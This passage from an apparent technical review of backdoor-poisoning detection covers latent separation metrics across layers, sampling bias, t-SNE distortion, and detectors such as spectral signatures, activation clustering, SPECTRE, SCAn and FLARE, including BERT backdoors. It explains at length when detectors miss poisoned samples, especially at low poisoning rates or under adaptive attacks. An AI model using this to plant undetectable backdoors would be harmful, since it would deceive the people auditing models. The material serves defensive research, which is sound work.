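| CDBI | 0 upward | lower | both groups and the source class of each poisoned sample | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0 to 2 | higher | both groups and a kernel width | 1.23 | 0.91 |
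| Energy distance, squared | 0 upward | higher | both groups | 6.22 | 2.67 |
| Wasserstein-2 distance | 0 upward | higher | both groups | 4 | 3.37 |
| Sliced-Wasserstein distance | 0 upward | higher | both groups and many random directions | 4 | 3.37 |
| DSWD | 0 upward | higher | clean data, the trigger and the prediction layer's weights | depends on the weights | depends on the weights |
| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.5 (chance) to 1 | higher | both groups, with some samples held out | 1 | 0.5 |

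## How layer, sample and baseline change the result

The worked example used one number per image and two fixed groups. With a real network, an evaluator has to choose a layer, a set of samples and a baseline. These choices can change a single model's score from near-perfect separation to no separation.

### The choice of layer

Researchers usually measure the penultimate layer, as Tajalli and colleagues do for the silhouette score, CDBI and DSWD. Wang and colleagues justify using the last layers by arguing that the trigger's signal grows from layer to layer and that each class's representations become flatter, which makes linear methods more suitable. For stop signs, their flatness metric, which is zero for data in a flat space, fell from 0.22 at the input to 0.04 at the last layer. But they measured this in a benign network, and the metric describes the shape of one class, so the result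 doesn't show at which layer poisoned and clean samples are furthest apart.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, looked for the layer where clean and triggered inputs separate most. They ran six attacks on two image datasets and two networks. At each layer, they averaged the representations of some clean target-class images and measured how closely other clean images and triggered inputs aligned in direction with that average, using only inputs that the network assigned to the target class. Clean images aligned with the average some layers before triggered inputs did, so the gap was widest between those points, in the second half of the network but not always at the penultimate layer. For a patch attack on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network trained on traffic signs, triggered inputs were aligned nearly as closely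 as clean images by the end of the feature extractor.

The choice of layer can make a large difference to a defender. On the same traffic-sign network, activation clustering, which uses the last hidden layer, found 0.3% of the triggered inputs from the patch attack and none from a blending attack. Jebreel and colleagues' detector, which uses the layers where the gap is usually widest, found at least 99.99% of the triggered inputs from each of the six attacks and wrongly flagged 5 to 7% of clean images. The layer may not explain the whole difference, because activation clustering looks for clusters, while their detector measures similarity to known clean images.

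The clearest layer-by-layer figures come from *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022). Chen, Yang and colleagues put six backdoors into BERT, a 12-layer language model that they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They scored each input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The table shows how well that distance distinguished triggered from clean test inputs, measured as AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance.

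| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet-RW (rare word as trigger) | 54.5 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 99.95 |
| BadNet-SL (sentence as trigger) | 50.0 | 89.7 | 99.7 | 75.2 |
| RIPPLES (built to survive further training) | 50.6 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 51.8 |
| LWP (poisons layer by layer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 86.2 |
| EP (changes only the trigger word's embedding) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 78.6 |
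| DFEP (EP without task data) | 54.2 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 78.5 |

An evaluator who measured only layer 12 would conclude that RIPPLES leaves almost no separation between backdoored and clean inputs, although the two separate nearly perfectly at layer 6. Where the attacker changed the model does not by itself explain which layers show separation. EP and DFEP both edit the input embedding, but EP is clearly visible at layer 1 and DFEP barely is. Layer 9 works well for all six attacks, but an evaluator could not easily have picked it in advance, and it may not work as well for another model or task.

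Image classifiers show a similar pattern under all-to-all attacks, where the trigger makes the model predict the class after the true one instead of a single target class for every input. In plots from *FLARE*, backdoored inputs with a patch trigger separated from clean inputs in shallow and middle layers and less in deeper ones. Those with a warping trigger showed little separation in most layers.

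In some studies, later layers work better or depth hardly matters. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested a detector of backdoored models at five depths of ResNet-18. Its accuracy on a patch attack rose from 74% at the ninth convolutional layer to 96% at the last. The detector classifies whole models, so this is only indirect evidence about separation. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), a detector for a language model performed about equally well from layer 14 to layer 26, though its best feature missed 75% of the backdoor activations.

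In a transformer, researchers must choose which tokens to measure as well as which layer, because each layer contains a vector for every token. An image transformer has one token for each small square of the picture and usually an extra classification token that it uses to make its prediction. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) computed the average displacement that the trigger caused and added it to the activations of clean images. Across 33 models, adding it to only the classification token sent 67.6% of the images to the target class, while adding it to all tokens sent 93.7%.

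The effect also varied by layer. In the classification token, it usually appeared over two or three layers, which came earlier for subtle, distributed triggers such as warping than for fixed patterns. For any one attack, these layers were similar across datasets. Fixed patterns had a strong effect through all tokens from the earliest layers, so measuring only the classification token would miss this effect in those layers.

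An evaluator can avoid missing a separation by reporting the score at every layer. Plain distances are unsuitable for this because representation vectors have different lengths at different depths, but AUROC and cosine similarity do not depend on length. Measuring every layer takes more computation, and Abbasi and colleagues note that methods that combine layers are still sensitive to which layers the evaluator includes.

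### Sampling error in 512 dimensions

Suppose the backdoor leaves no separation at all. Draw 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean representations from the same Gaussian distribution in 512 dimensions, with variance 1 in every dimension. The true means are identical, but the sample means are not. In one dimension, the mean of 150 values has variance 1/150 and the mean of 5,000 has variance 1/5000. Their difference has the sum of these variances, which is also its expected square. Over all 512 dimensions,

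E‖μ_P − μ_B‖² = 512 × (1/150 + 1/5000) ≈ 3.5

The apparent distance between the means is therefore about √3.5 ≈ 1.9. The error in each dimension is tiny, but the errors are squared before they are added, so they cannot cancel.

With the true covariance, the Mahalanobis distance D between the sample means would also be 1.9. The formula Φ(−D/2) would then give a classifier error rate of about 17%, but the true rate for two identical groups of equal size is 50%.

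The error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 15 poisoned samples the apparent distance is 5.9, and with 2,500 it is 0.55. An evaluator who lowers the poisoning rate could therefore measure a larger distance between the means even if the two distributions were identical.

Real representations have unequal variances and correlated dimensions. For independent samples, the general form is

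E‖μ_P − μ_B‖² = (true distance)² + tr(Σ_P)/n_P + tr(Σ_B)/n_B

where n is the size of a group and tr(Σ), the trace of its covariance matrix, is the sum of its variances over all dimensions. With a true distance of 2 in the example, the apparent distance is √(4 + 3.5) ≈ 2.7. One can estimate the last two terms from the data and subtract them. The corrected square will sometimes be slightly negative, which is what one should expect of an unbiased estimate when the true value is zero.

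The silhouette score has little of this bias, because a point's average distance to its own group leaves out the point itself. MMD is biased upward if it counts each point as its own neighbour, and leaving out those pairs removes the bias. The Davies-Bouldin index should be infinite for two identical distributions, but in the example it is about 24. CDBI further splits the 150 samples into nine source classes of about 17 each, which lowers the index for complete overlap to about 8. These values apply to the raw 512 dimensions and can't be used to judge scores computed on a two-dimensional plot.

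### Why a probe needs held-out data

A linear probe has a more severe version of the same problem, since a boundary in 512 dimensions can divide up to 513 points whatever their labels. Counting equations shows why. Take 300 representations and give each an arbitrary label y of +1 or −1. A probe that fits them exactly has to satisfy 300 equations, one per sample:

v · z_i + c = y_i

The 512 entries of v and the constant c make 513 unknowns. If none of the points lies in the flat space spanned by the others, the 300 equations are independent, so every choice of labels has a family of solutions with 213 free dimensions.

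More data weakens the effect slowly. A linear boundary can still produce half of all possible labellings of 1,026 points in general position. Even with the full set of 5,150 samples, training scores are unreliable. Fitting the best Fisher direction to the identical groups from the last example and scoring the same samples gives an AUROC of about 0.92. Each poisoned sample helped set the mean that defines the direction, so it lies slightly further along that direction than a new sample would.

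If clean and poisoned inputs did not separate, the AUROC on held-out samples would be about 0.5, but a small held-out set makes it noisy. With 50 poisoned samples, chance alone moves the AUROC by about 0.04 in either direction, so 0.57 would be weak evidence of separation.

The same applies to every quantity the evaluator estimates. Chen and colleagues used 80% of their clean validation data to estimate class means and covariances, and the other 20% to find the normal range of distances. When they used the same samples for both, the estimates overfitted, and the false alarm rate on test data no longer matched the rate on validation data. Choosing a layer is also fitting, so an evaluator who tries 12 layers and reports the best should compute its score on samples not used to choose it.

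### What t-SNE does to distances

Many claims about separation rest on t-SNE plots. The method turns the distances from each point into weights that express how likely every other point is to be its neighbour, and then arranges the points on a plane so that similar weights result. The weight that point i gives to point j is

exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / (sum of the same expression over all other points)

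where d_ij is their distance and σ_i is a width that the method sets for each point. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels. The plot does not change.

If any two samples in the same group are 1 apart and any two in different groups are 3 apart, every point has a silhouette of (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67. Adding 99 to every squared distance raises the distance within groups to √100 = 10 and the distance between groups to √108 = 10.4, so the silhouette drops to 0.04. In high-dimensional data, this corresponds to giving each sample a large component that no other sample shares. Both datasets produce the same t-SNE plots.

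In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property to prove that a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score as close to zero as one likes. The groups in their example are still distinct, so the plot exaggerates a real gap, but in other cases there may be no meaningful gap. When they started with 200 points all the same distance apart and changed the distances by about 1%, they obtained very different plots. They also prove that t-SNE cannot show a single point lying far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. A handful of poisoned samples could be hidden inside a cluster in the same way.

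Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. Strong separation should therefore appear in the plot, but we can't infer it from a clear plot. This limitation affects the silhouette scores and CDBI values that Tajalli and colleagues computed on t-SNE coordinates, and the layer comparison in *FLARE*, which consists of t-SNE plots.

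### Unequal groups

Principal component analysis (PCA), another common way to make such plots, shows the directions in which the data vary most. It preserves distances better, but it can miss a small group. Suppose the trigger shifts representations by 4 along a direction in which the clean and poisoned groups each have variance 1. If the groups are equally large, the shift adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4 to the variance in that direction, for a total of 5. With 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean samples, it adds only 0.029 × 0.971 × 4² ≈ 0.45, for a total of about 1.45. If all images also vary for some unrelated reason in another direction, with a variance of 3, that direction would rank below the trigger's in the first case and above it in the second. In the second case, the plot could leave out the trigger's direction even though the shift is the same size.

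Discarding clean samples until the groups are equal solves this but increases the sampling error. With 150 samples in each group, the apparent distance between identical distributions rises from 1.9 to 2.6. Keeping all the samples and weighting the two groups equally is usually better.

When Tajalli and colleagues cut the poisoning rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 0.3%, the silhouette score fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while DSWD rose from 2.01 to 2.54. Separation therefore appears to decrease when measured by silhouette score but increase when measured by DSWD. The lower rate may have changed the backdoor itself, but it also reduced the number of poisoned samples used to compute the silhouette score. DSWD is computed from triggered test inputs, whose number does not depend on the poisoning rate.

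### Poisoned samples or triggered inputs

When an attack uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time, the silhouette score and DSWD also measure the effects of triggers of different strengths. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack, Tajalli and colleagues measured an average pixel change (Euclidean distance) of 3.4 in the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 10.0 in the triggered inputs. For Adap-Patch, the values were 2.1 and 6.8.

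At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Narcissus had a silhouette score of −0.007, which suggests complete mixing, and a DSWD of 1.90, close to the 2.01 of the patch attack at 5%. The backdoor worked despite the low silhouette score, with an ASR of 98.9%. The poisoned samples are real images of the target class with a faint pattern added, so they unsurprisingly lie among other images of that class. Triggered inputs come from other classes and carry a stronger pattern. The silhouette score is therefore relevant to a defender who wants to clean the training set, but it gives little information about whether they could recognise a triggered input later.

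Comparing poisoned training samples with clean test images can also mislead. The network has already fitted its training images, so their representations can differ from those of new images even without a trigger. Comparing clean training images with clean test images measures that difference.

The result depends on whether the evaluator includes triggered inputs that fail to reach the target class. Jebreel and colleagues left them out. For an attack with an ASR of 30%, this removes 70% of the triggered inputs, so the result describes only the successful ones. With the failures included, the result describes how far the trigger moves an average input.

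### Baselines and controls

A paired comparison needs a baseline that measures how far the same trigger moves representations in a benign model. Suppose the trigger moves them by 6 in the backdoored model and by 5 in the benign one, and clean representations are equally spread out in both. Most of the displacement would then occur without the backdoor.

Changing the baseline can reverse how attacks rank. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Tajalli and colleagues, DFST, an attack that restyles the whole image, had a TAC of 6.4, against 3.9 for a patch attack. They then multiplied each channel's ratio of backdoored to benign TAC by an estimate of the channel's influence on later layers, and DFST scored 3.7 against 16.2 for the patch attack. The benign baseline is probably not the only reason for the reversal, because the second score averages over channels while TAC takes the largest value.

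A benign model is a misleading baseline for the same-label comparison. It classifies a truck with a patch as a truck and places it far from the birds, so it shows a large separation without any backdoor. A better test is to add the patch to clean bird images and compare them with the unaltered bird images in both the benign and backdoored models, so that the source class is the same. Another option is to train a model on the same trucks labelled "bird" but without the patch. Any separation in that model comes from the wrong labels, not the trigger.

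If no benign model is available, the evaluator can add a different pattern of the same size and contrast as the trigger to the backdoored model's inputs. If this pattern and the trigger cause the same displacement, the model is sensitive to patterns in general.

Permuting the labels shows how large a score sampling error alone can produce. The evaluator pools the 5,150 samples, labels a random 150 as "poisoned" and recomputes the score, perhaps 999 times. In the Gaussian example, most of the resulting distances would lie between 1.75 and 2.0, so an observed distance of 1.9 would be unremarkable and one of 2.7 would be far outside the range. For a probe, each repetition has to include the fitting and any choice of layer. In a paired comparison, the evaluator instead swaps the clean and triggered versions of randomly chosen images. A significant result shows only that the two groups differ,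 and the cause may be something other than a backdoor, such as one group containing more trucks and the other more birds.

Repeating the training with several random seeds shows how much a score varies between training runs. It does not reveal sampling bias, because the spurious distance of 1.9 would appear in every run. Tajalli and colleagues trained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds each. The scores typically varied by only 1.4% for DSWD, 2.9% for the silhouette score and 6% for CDBI. WaNet was less stable. Its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and it left less trace in the two runs where the backdoor was weaker.

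The order of the attacks was less reliable than the values. Changing the seed changed the order of about two of the six pairs of attacks on average, for both DSWD and CDBI. Three of the four attacks had DSWD values between 1.90 and 2.11 in every run. Tajalli and colleagues trained each configuration only once in their main experiments, so a DSWD difference of 0.1 between two attacks there is too small to show which attack separates backdoored and clean inputs more.

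## Detecting separation without knowing which samples are poisoned

A defender with a suspect training set cannot compute the measures described so far, because the poisoned samples carry the same label as the clean samples of the target class. The defender can instead look for signs that one class contains two groups. Most methods train a network on the suspect data, collect the representations of all samples with a given label, and search for a direction or a split that a single group would be unlikely to produce.

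### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues published one of the first such methods in 2018. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set.
2. For each label, compute the mean μ of the representations and subtract it from each of them.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred representations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centred representations as its rows.
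4. Give each sample the score ((f(x) − μ) · v)², its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

In the worked example a representation is a single number, so v has only one possible direction. Suppose the class "bird" contains 300 clean birds, 100 each at -1, 0 and 1, and three poisoned trucks at 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 0.04. No bird scores above 1.1, while the trucks score 8.8, 15.7 and 24.6, so removing the four highest scores removes all the trucks and one bird. Poisoned cats at -3, -4 and -5 would also score far above the birds, because the score is the squared distance from the mean.

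The method depends on the poisoned samples being a minority. With only three birds and three trucks, the mean would be 2, and both groups would have scores of 1, 4 and 9.

The defender does not know the target class, so the method removes samples from every class. On CIFAR-10, a defender who allows for 500 poisoned images would discard 750 images from each of the ten classes. At least 7,000 of the 7,500 discarded images would be clean.

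Tran and colleagues also give a condition for success. Let ε be the poisoned share of the samples with the target label. They call the clean and poisoned samples ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t meets two requirements. Fewer than a share ε of the clean samples may lie further than t from the mean along v, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned samples may lie closer than t. They prove that such a threshold exists if

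‖μ_P − μ_B‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, ε is 0.091 and the means must be at least 8.1σ apart. With 125 poisoned images, the required distance is 15.7σ.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work at smaller distances. It also doesn't quite guarantee that the fifth step removes every poisoned image. With 250 poisoned images, the definition allows up to 238 clean images beyond the threshold. If these all scored higher than the poisoned images, removing 375 images would leave more than 100 poisoned ones in the training set.

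In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, the method removed most of the poisoned images. Tran and colleagues used small triggers (a single pixel, an X or an L), and in one case the poisoned images raised the largest singular value of the target class from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. In their main tests with 500 poisoned images, one round of removal left at most seven. With 250, it usually left fewer than 25, and 57 in the worst case. In that worst case, the retrained network's ASR was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. When they made the target class more varied by merging cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", the method removed every poisoned image.

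### Why a low poisoning rate hurts

The method finds poisoned samples only if they change the direction of greatest variance. Write Δ for the difference μ_P − μ_B. Along any direction u of length 1, the variance of the mixed class is

(1 − ε) × (clean variance) + ε × (poisoned variance) + ε(1 − ε) × (u · Δ)²

Only the last term comes from the distance between the poisoned and clean means, and it shrinks almost in proportion to ε. In the earlier principal component analysis example, the trigger shifted representations by 4 along a direction with variance 1, and an unrelated property of the images had a variance of 3. With 150 poisoned samples among 5,000 clean ones, the last term is about 0.45, so the unrelated direction still has the greatest variance. The scores then measure a property such as lighting, and poisoned samples score no higher than clean ones.

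The trigger's direction comes first in this example only if ε(1 − ε) × 4² exceeds 2, which requires a poisoned share of about 14.6%, or about 860 images. With 150 images, the shift would have to be 8.4 instead of 4. Tran and colleagues' condition requires a shift of 25 because it has to cover the worst case.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) observed this failure on CIFAR-10 in *SPECTRE*. They added a single-pixel trigger to photographs of trucks, labelled them "deer", and applied the spectral method. With 500 poisoned images, the method reduced the ASR from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the ASR after retraining was 88.0%, compared with 89.0% without any defence. With 125, the ASR rose from 62.7% to 83.4%.

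Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the method's removal of clean images. That effect seems too small to explain it, because even if all 187 removed images were clean, the poisoned share of the class would have risen only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Variation between training runs may account for much of the rise.

Their result at 250 images also conflicts with that of Tran and colleagues, who succeeded with the same number on a similar network. The target class alone doesn't explain the conflict, because "deer" was also the target in some of the successful tests. The source class, the trigger or details of the training may explain it.

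### Splitting a class into two clusters

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* applies the same assumption more directly. The method collects the activations of the last hidden layer, sorts them by class and reduces them to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. It then applies 2-means, which divides the points into two clusters so that each point is as close as possible to the centre of its own cluster.

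Since 2-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, the defender needs a way to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The paper tests three:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes usually split into roughly equal halves, and at worst 70 to 30. Classes with 15% poisoned samples split 85 to 15.
- **Silhouette score.** In the paper's tests, clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so no threshold classifies all of them correctly. A class of traffic warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poisoned samples.
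- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Clean samples mostly get the label they already have, whereas poisoned samples mostly get the label of their source class. This worked best but requires another training run.

With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, clustering the activations identified poisoned samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images.

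A low poisoning rate hurts this method for the same reason it hurts the spectral one. 2-means looks for the split with the most variance between the two clusters. Separating the poisoned samples gives a between-cluster variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², which is 0.45 for the 150 samples in the example. If the clean birds follow a Gaussian distribution, splitting them in half along the unrelated direction gives 2/π times the variance in that direction, or 1.9. The algorithm would therefore divide the birds by lighting. The two clusters would be about equal in size, and reclassification would label most samples in both as birds, so the class would pass as clean.

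### Removing the clean samples' own variation

SPECTRE, the detector that Hayase and colleagues propose, deals with the unrelated variation first. It rescales the representations so that the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction, an operation called whitening:

z → Σ_B^(−1/2) (z − μ_B)

In the example, whitening reduces the variance along the unrelated direction from 3 to 1. Along the trigger's direction, the clean variance stays at 1 and the poisoned samples add 0.45, so this direction now has the largest variance. The distance between the two means after whitening is their Mahalanobis distance.

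Σ_B is the covariance of the clean samples, but the defender does not know which samples are clean. Using the covariance of the whole class would also scale the trigger's direction down from 1.45 to 1, so it would no longer stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes this argument formally. After ordinary whitening, all directions have the same variance, so principal component analysis in effect picks one at random. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which limits how far a small share of outlying samples can move the estimated mean and covariance.

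Robust estimation needs far more samples than dimensions, but the representations in these tests had 4,096 dimensions and each CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE therefore first projects the representations onto their top k singular vectors. If k is too small, the projection can lose the trigger's direction, and if k is too large, the clean samples no longer look Gaussian. With k fixed at 100, the method found only 4% of the poisoned samples in the worst case. SPECTRE instead tries many values of k. For each one, it removes the suspected samples and uses the remaining ones to whiten all the data. It then keeps the k with the highest average outlier score. This procedure found 87% of the poisoned samples in the worst case.

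The outlier score itself is a compromise between two simpler ones. The squared length of a whitened representation counts all directions equally, so a signal in one direction can drown in the noise of the others. The squared projection onto the top direction misses signals that spread over several directions. The quantum entropy (QUE) score weights the directions by how much they vary:

score(z) = zᵀ Q z / tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1) )

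Here S is the covariance of the whitened data, ‖S‖ its largest eigenvalue and I the identity matrix. Setting α to 0 gives the squared length, up to a constant, and a very large α gives the squared projection. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In one test with 500 poisoned images, the projection alone missed 118, the length missed 3 and the QUE score missed none.

The table shows the ASR in percent after removal and retraining, for the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10.

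| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |

The clustering column may understate what activation clustering can do. Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to search, but then removed images from it at random, 1.5 times as many as were poisoned. If the cluster contained all the poisoned images and many clean ones, this would remove only some of the poisoned images.

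SPECTRE also did well on clean-label attacks. In one test, it found all 125 poisoned images, while clustering found 17 and the spectral method found one. When Hayase and colleagues replaced the robust covariance with the ordinary one, the number SPECTRE found for the single-pixel trigger fell from 124 of 125 to 51. It may still have found some because the QUE score reduces to a sample's total length when all directions vary equally.

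SPECTRE still assumes that the clean samples are roughly Gaussian in the chosen dimensions and that the poisoned samples stand out in at least one of them. It also needs the number of poisoned samples as an input. Whitening cannot reveal a group of poisoned samples that is too small. In the example, 15 poisoned samples would add only 0.05 to the variance in the trigger's direction, while with 5,000 samples in 50 dimensions, sampling error alone makes the largest measured variance about 1.2 when every true variance is 1.

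### Learning from other classes

A defender can also estimate the clean covariance from other classes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, introduced SCAn for this purpose. They assume that every representation is the sum of two parts:

z = μ_c + e

All samples of class c share the identity μ_c. If the variation e, such as the pose or lighting of a face, follows the same distribution in every class, a small set of clean data from all classes is enough to estimate the covariance of e. The defender can then apply that estimate to a class that may be poisoned.

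SCAn then asks whether each class fits better as one group or as two. It starts from a random division, computes the two means and reassigns each sample according to its projection onto the Fisher direction, repeating this until the groups stop changing. The test statistic compares each sample's squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean with its squared distance to the mean of its own group:

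J = sum over samples of [ D(z, μ_class)² − D(z, μ_group)² ]

SCAn flags a class if its J, suitably scaled, lies far from the median of all classes.

The assumption about variation fits faces and traffic signs, because different people smile in similar ways and all signs appear under the same range of lighting. It fits CIFAR-10 less well, because birds vary in ways that trucks do not.

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for source-specific backdoors, in which the trigger works only on images from certain classes. In their tests on traffic signs, everyday objects and faces, J was orders of magnitude higher for the target class than for clean classes. When activation clustering was tested on a source-specific backdoor on traffic signs, its silhouette scores did not distinguish the target class from the others. SCAn still worked when the clean data was 0.3% of the whole dataset, and in another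 test when 17% of the supposedly clean data was contaminated.

These tests used high poisoning rates, however. The poisoned images made up 2% of the training set, which on traffic signs is about 800 images, nearly as many as the average class contains. SCAn does not escape the problem of low rates. If μ_class and μ_group are ordinary averages and the groups are correct, J works out as

J = n × ε(1 − ε) × D²

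where n is the number of samples in the class and D is the Mahalanobis distance between the clean and poisoned means. For 150 poisoned samples at a distance of 4, that is 0.45 per sample. Cutting a clean Gaussian class in half gives 2/π, or 0.64 per sample. Accounting for the clean variation thus lowers the hurdle from 1.9 to 0.64 in the example, but the poisoned samples are still below it.

All these detectors look mainly for groups with different means. According to *FLARE*, Beatrix (Ma et al., 2022) uses Gram matrices instead. A Gram matrix contains the products of each pair of channels' activations, so it records which channels are active together. Suppose half the clean samples activate only channel 1 and the other half only channel 2, while half the poisoned samples activate both channels and the other half neither. Each channel then has the same mean and variance in the two groups.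 But the average product of the two channels is 0 for clean samples and 0.5 for poisoned ones, so the Gram matrix differs between the groups. Beatrix doesn't assume that the means differ, but it still relies on some statistical difference between poisoned and clean samples in the activations it examines.

### What a negative result means

Qi and colleagues showed in the ICLR 2023 version of their work that an attacker who can only poison training data can suppress the separation between poisoned and clean samples while keeping the backdoor working.

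A defender who treats a negative result as proof of a clean dataset assumes that a backdoor always causes separation and that separation always triggers an alarm. The counterexample shows that the first assumption is false, and making a detector better at finding separation cannot fix this. The results with 125 poisoned images show that the second assumption can also fail, even when the attacker does nothing special to hide.

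How much a negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor therefore depends on the attacks one expects. Suppose that one dataset in ten contains a backdoor, and that a detector flags 95% of backdoored datasets and 5% of clean ones. If it does not flag a dataset, the probability that the dataset contains a backdoor falls from 10% to 0.6%. If every attacker uses an attack that the detector flags no more often than clean data, the probability stays at 10%. If half of them do, it falls to 5.5%. A defender can measure the detection rate for known attacks but not the share of attackers who will use an attack that suppresses the separation.

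### Combining all hidden layers

One reply to the counterexample is that separation may disappear from the last hidden layer but remain in other hidden layers. The FLARE detector therefore uses every hidden layer. For each channel, it compares the activations with the mean and variance that the network's batch normalisation layers already store, and it records the most unusual value. A sample's representation is the list of these values from every channel and layer.

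FLARE then reduces the dimensions with UMAP, which like t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together, and uses density to cluster the whole dataset at once instead of each class separately. The last layers separate the classes, so clean samples would normally form one cluster per class. FLARE drops those layers one at a time until the clean samples form a single stable cluster. It then divides the data into two main clusters and treats the one that stays whole over the wider range of density thresholds as poisoned. Poisoned samples should lie close together because they share the trigger's features, while clean samples should differ more among themselves.

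The main tests on CIFAR-10 cover 22 attacks, which are eight attack methods in up to three modes each. The modes are all-to-one (a single target class), all-to-all, and untargeted (a random label for each poisoned sample). The table gives the percentage of poisoned samples that each detector found.

| Mode | Attacks | Activation clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 8 | 90.4 to 99.9 for six, 0 for two | 98.1 to 100 |
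| All-to-all | 7 | 0 to 0.04 | 95.8 to 100 |
| Untargeted | 7 | 0 to 0.7 | 80.5 to 100 |

FLARE wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the clean samples in any of these tests, and 0.01% when the dataset contained no poisoned samples. It did worst on an untargeted version of WaNet, missing almost a fifth of the poisoned samples, but retraining on the remaining data still brought the ASR down to 1.8%.

The poisoning rate in these tests was 10% of the whole training set, or 5,000 images. In an all-to-one attack, that means about half of the images labelled with the target class are poisoned. In the clean-label attack, every image of the target class would be poisoned, which would explain why the network's clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.2%. These conditions are much easier than those with 125 or 150 poisoned images.

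*FLARE* includes two tests against attackers who try to avoid detection. The first lowered the poisoning rate for five attacks, and detection stayed close to 100%. But the lowest poisoning rate was 2%, or 1,000 images, well above the range in which the spectral method failed. The second used Adap-Patch, the attack by Qi and colleagues, again at a poisoning rate of 10%. FLARE found 92.1% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 1.05% of the clean ones.

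This second result is encouraging but hard to interpret. In the tests of Tajalli and colleagues, Adap-Patch worked well at a poisoning rate of 0.3% and poorly at 5%, so the backdoor may not have worked properly at 10%. FLARE also missed 7.9% of the poisoned samples, or 395 images, while the attack in those tests succeeded with 150. Measuring the ASR after retraining would show whether the remaining images are enough to implant the backdoor.

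Adap-Patch also predates FLARE, and Qi and colleagues aimed it at detectors that look for separation in one layer. A harder test would be an attack that reduces separation in all the layers FLARE uses, with a poisoning rate below 1%. FLARE also relies on batch normalisation, which many transformers do not use, and its false alarms depend on a stability threshold. They were rare at the default of 0.02, but at 0.05 FLARE flagged 34% of the clean samples under the clean-label attack and 41% under an all-to-all patch attack.

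### Influence instead of representations

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, look for poisoned samples by their effect on the network's weights. An influence function estimates how the trained weights would change if one training sample counted slightly more. The standard formula is

influence(x) = −H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on x)

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the training loss. Each sample then has a vector of influences in place of a representation, and the defender can apply the same clustering methods to these vectors.

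In the prediction layer, the gradient for the weights of class c is (p_c − y_c) z, where p_c is the predicted probability of the class, y_c is 1 for the sample's label and 0 otherwise, and z is the representation. If a poisoned and a clean sample have the same label and representation, they also have the same predicted probabilities, so their gradients in this layer are identical. Their influence can then differ only through the weights of earlier layers, where the two samples may have reached that representation in different ways. Multiplying by H⁻¹ also rescales directions by different amounts, somewhat as whitening does.

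Liu and colleagues report that the silhouette score for clean and poisoned samples was on average 122% higher with influences than with representations. That could be a rise from 0.1 to 0.22 or from 0.4 to 0.89, which would mean very different things for a detector. Across three datasets and eight attacks, the average attack success rate after defence was 3.8% with influences and 47.2% with representations.

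The method is a response to attacks that suppress separation between representations. Success against these attacks would show that they leave the influences of poisoned samples distinct. The method would need a separate test against an attacker who knows that the defender uses influence and tries to make poisoned samples affect the weights as clean ones do. It would also need a test at poisoning rates low enough to defeat the variance-based methods, because clustering influence vectors has the same difficulty with small groups as clustering representations.

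## Measures based on what a representation does to the output

Most of the measures described so far compare the positions of two groups of representations. An attacker can lower these scores by moving the groups closer together, but the trigger still has to change the network's output. Several newer measures therefore quantify how strongly a representation, a channel or a direction controls the prediction.

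### Relative competition score

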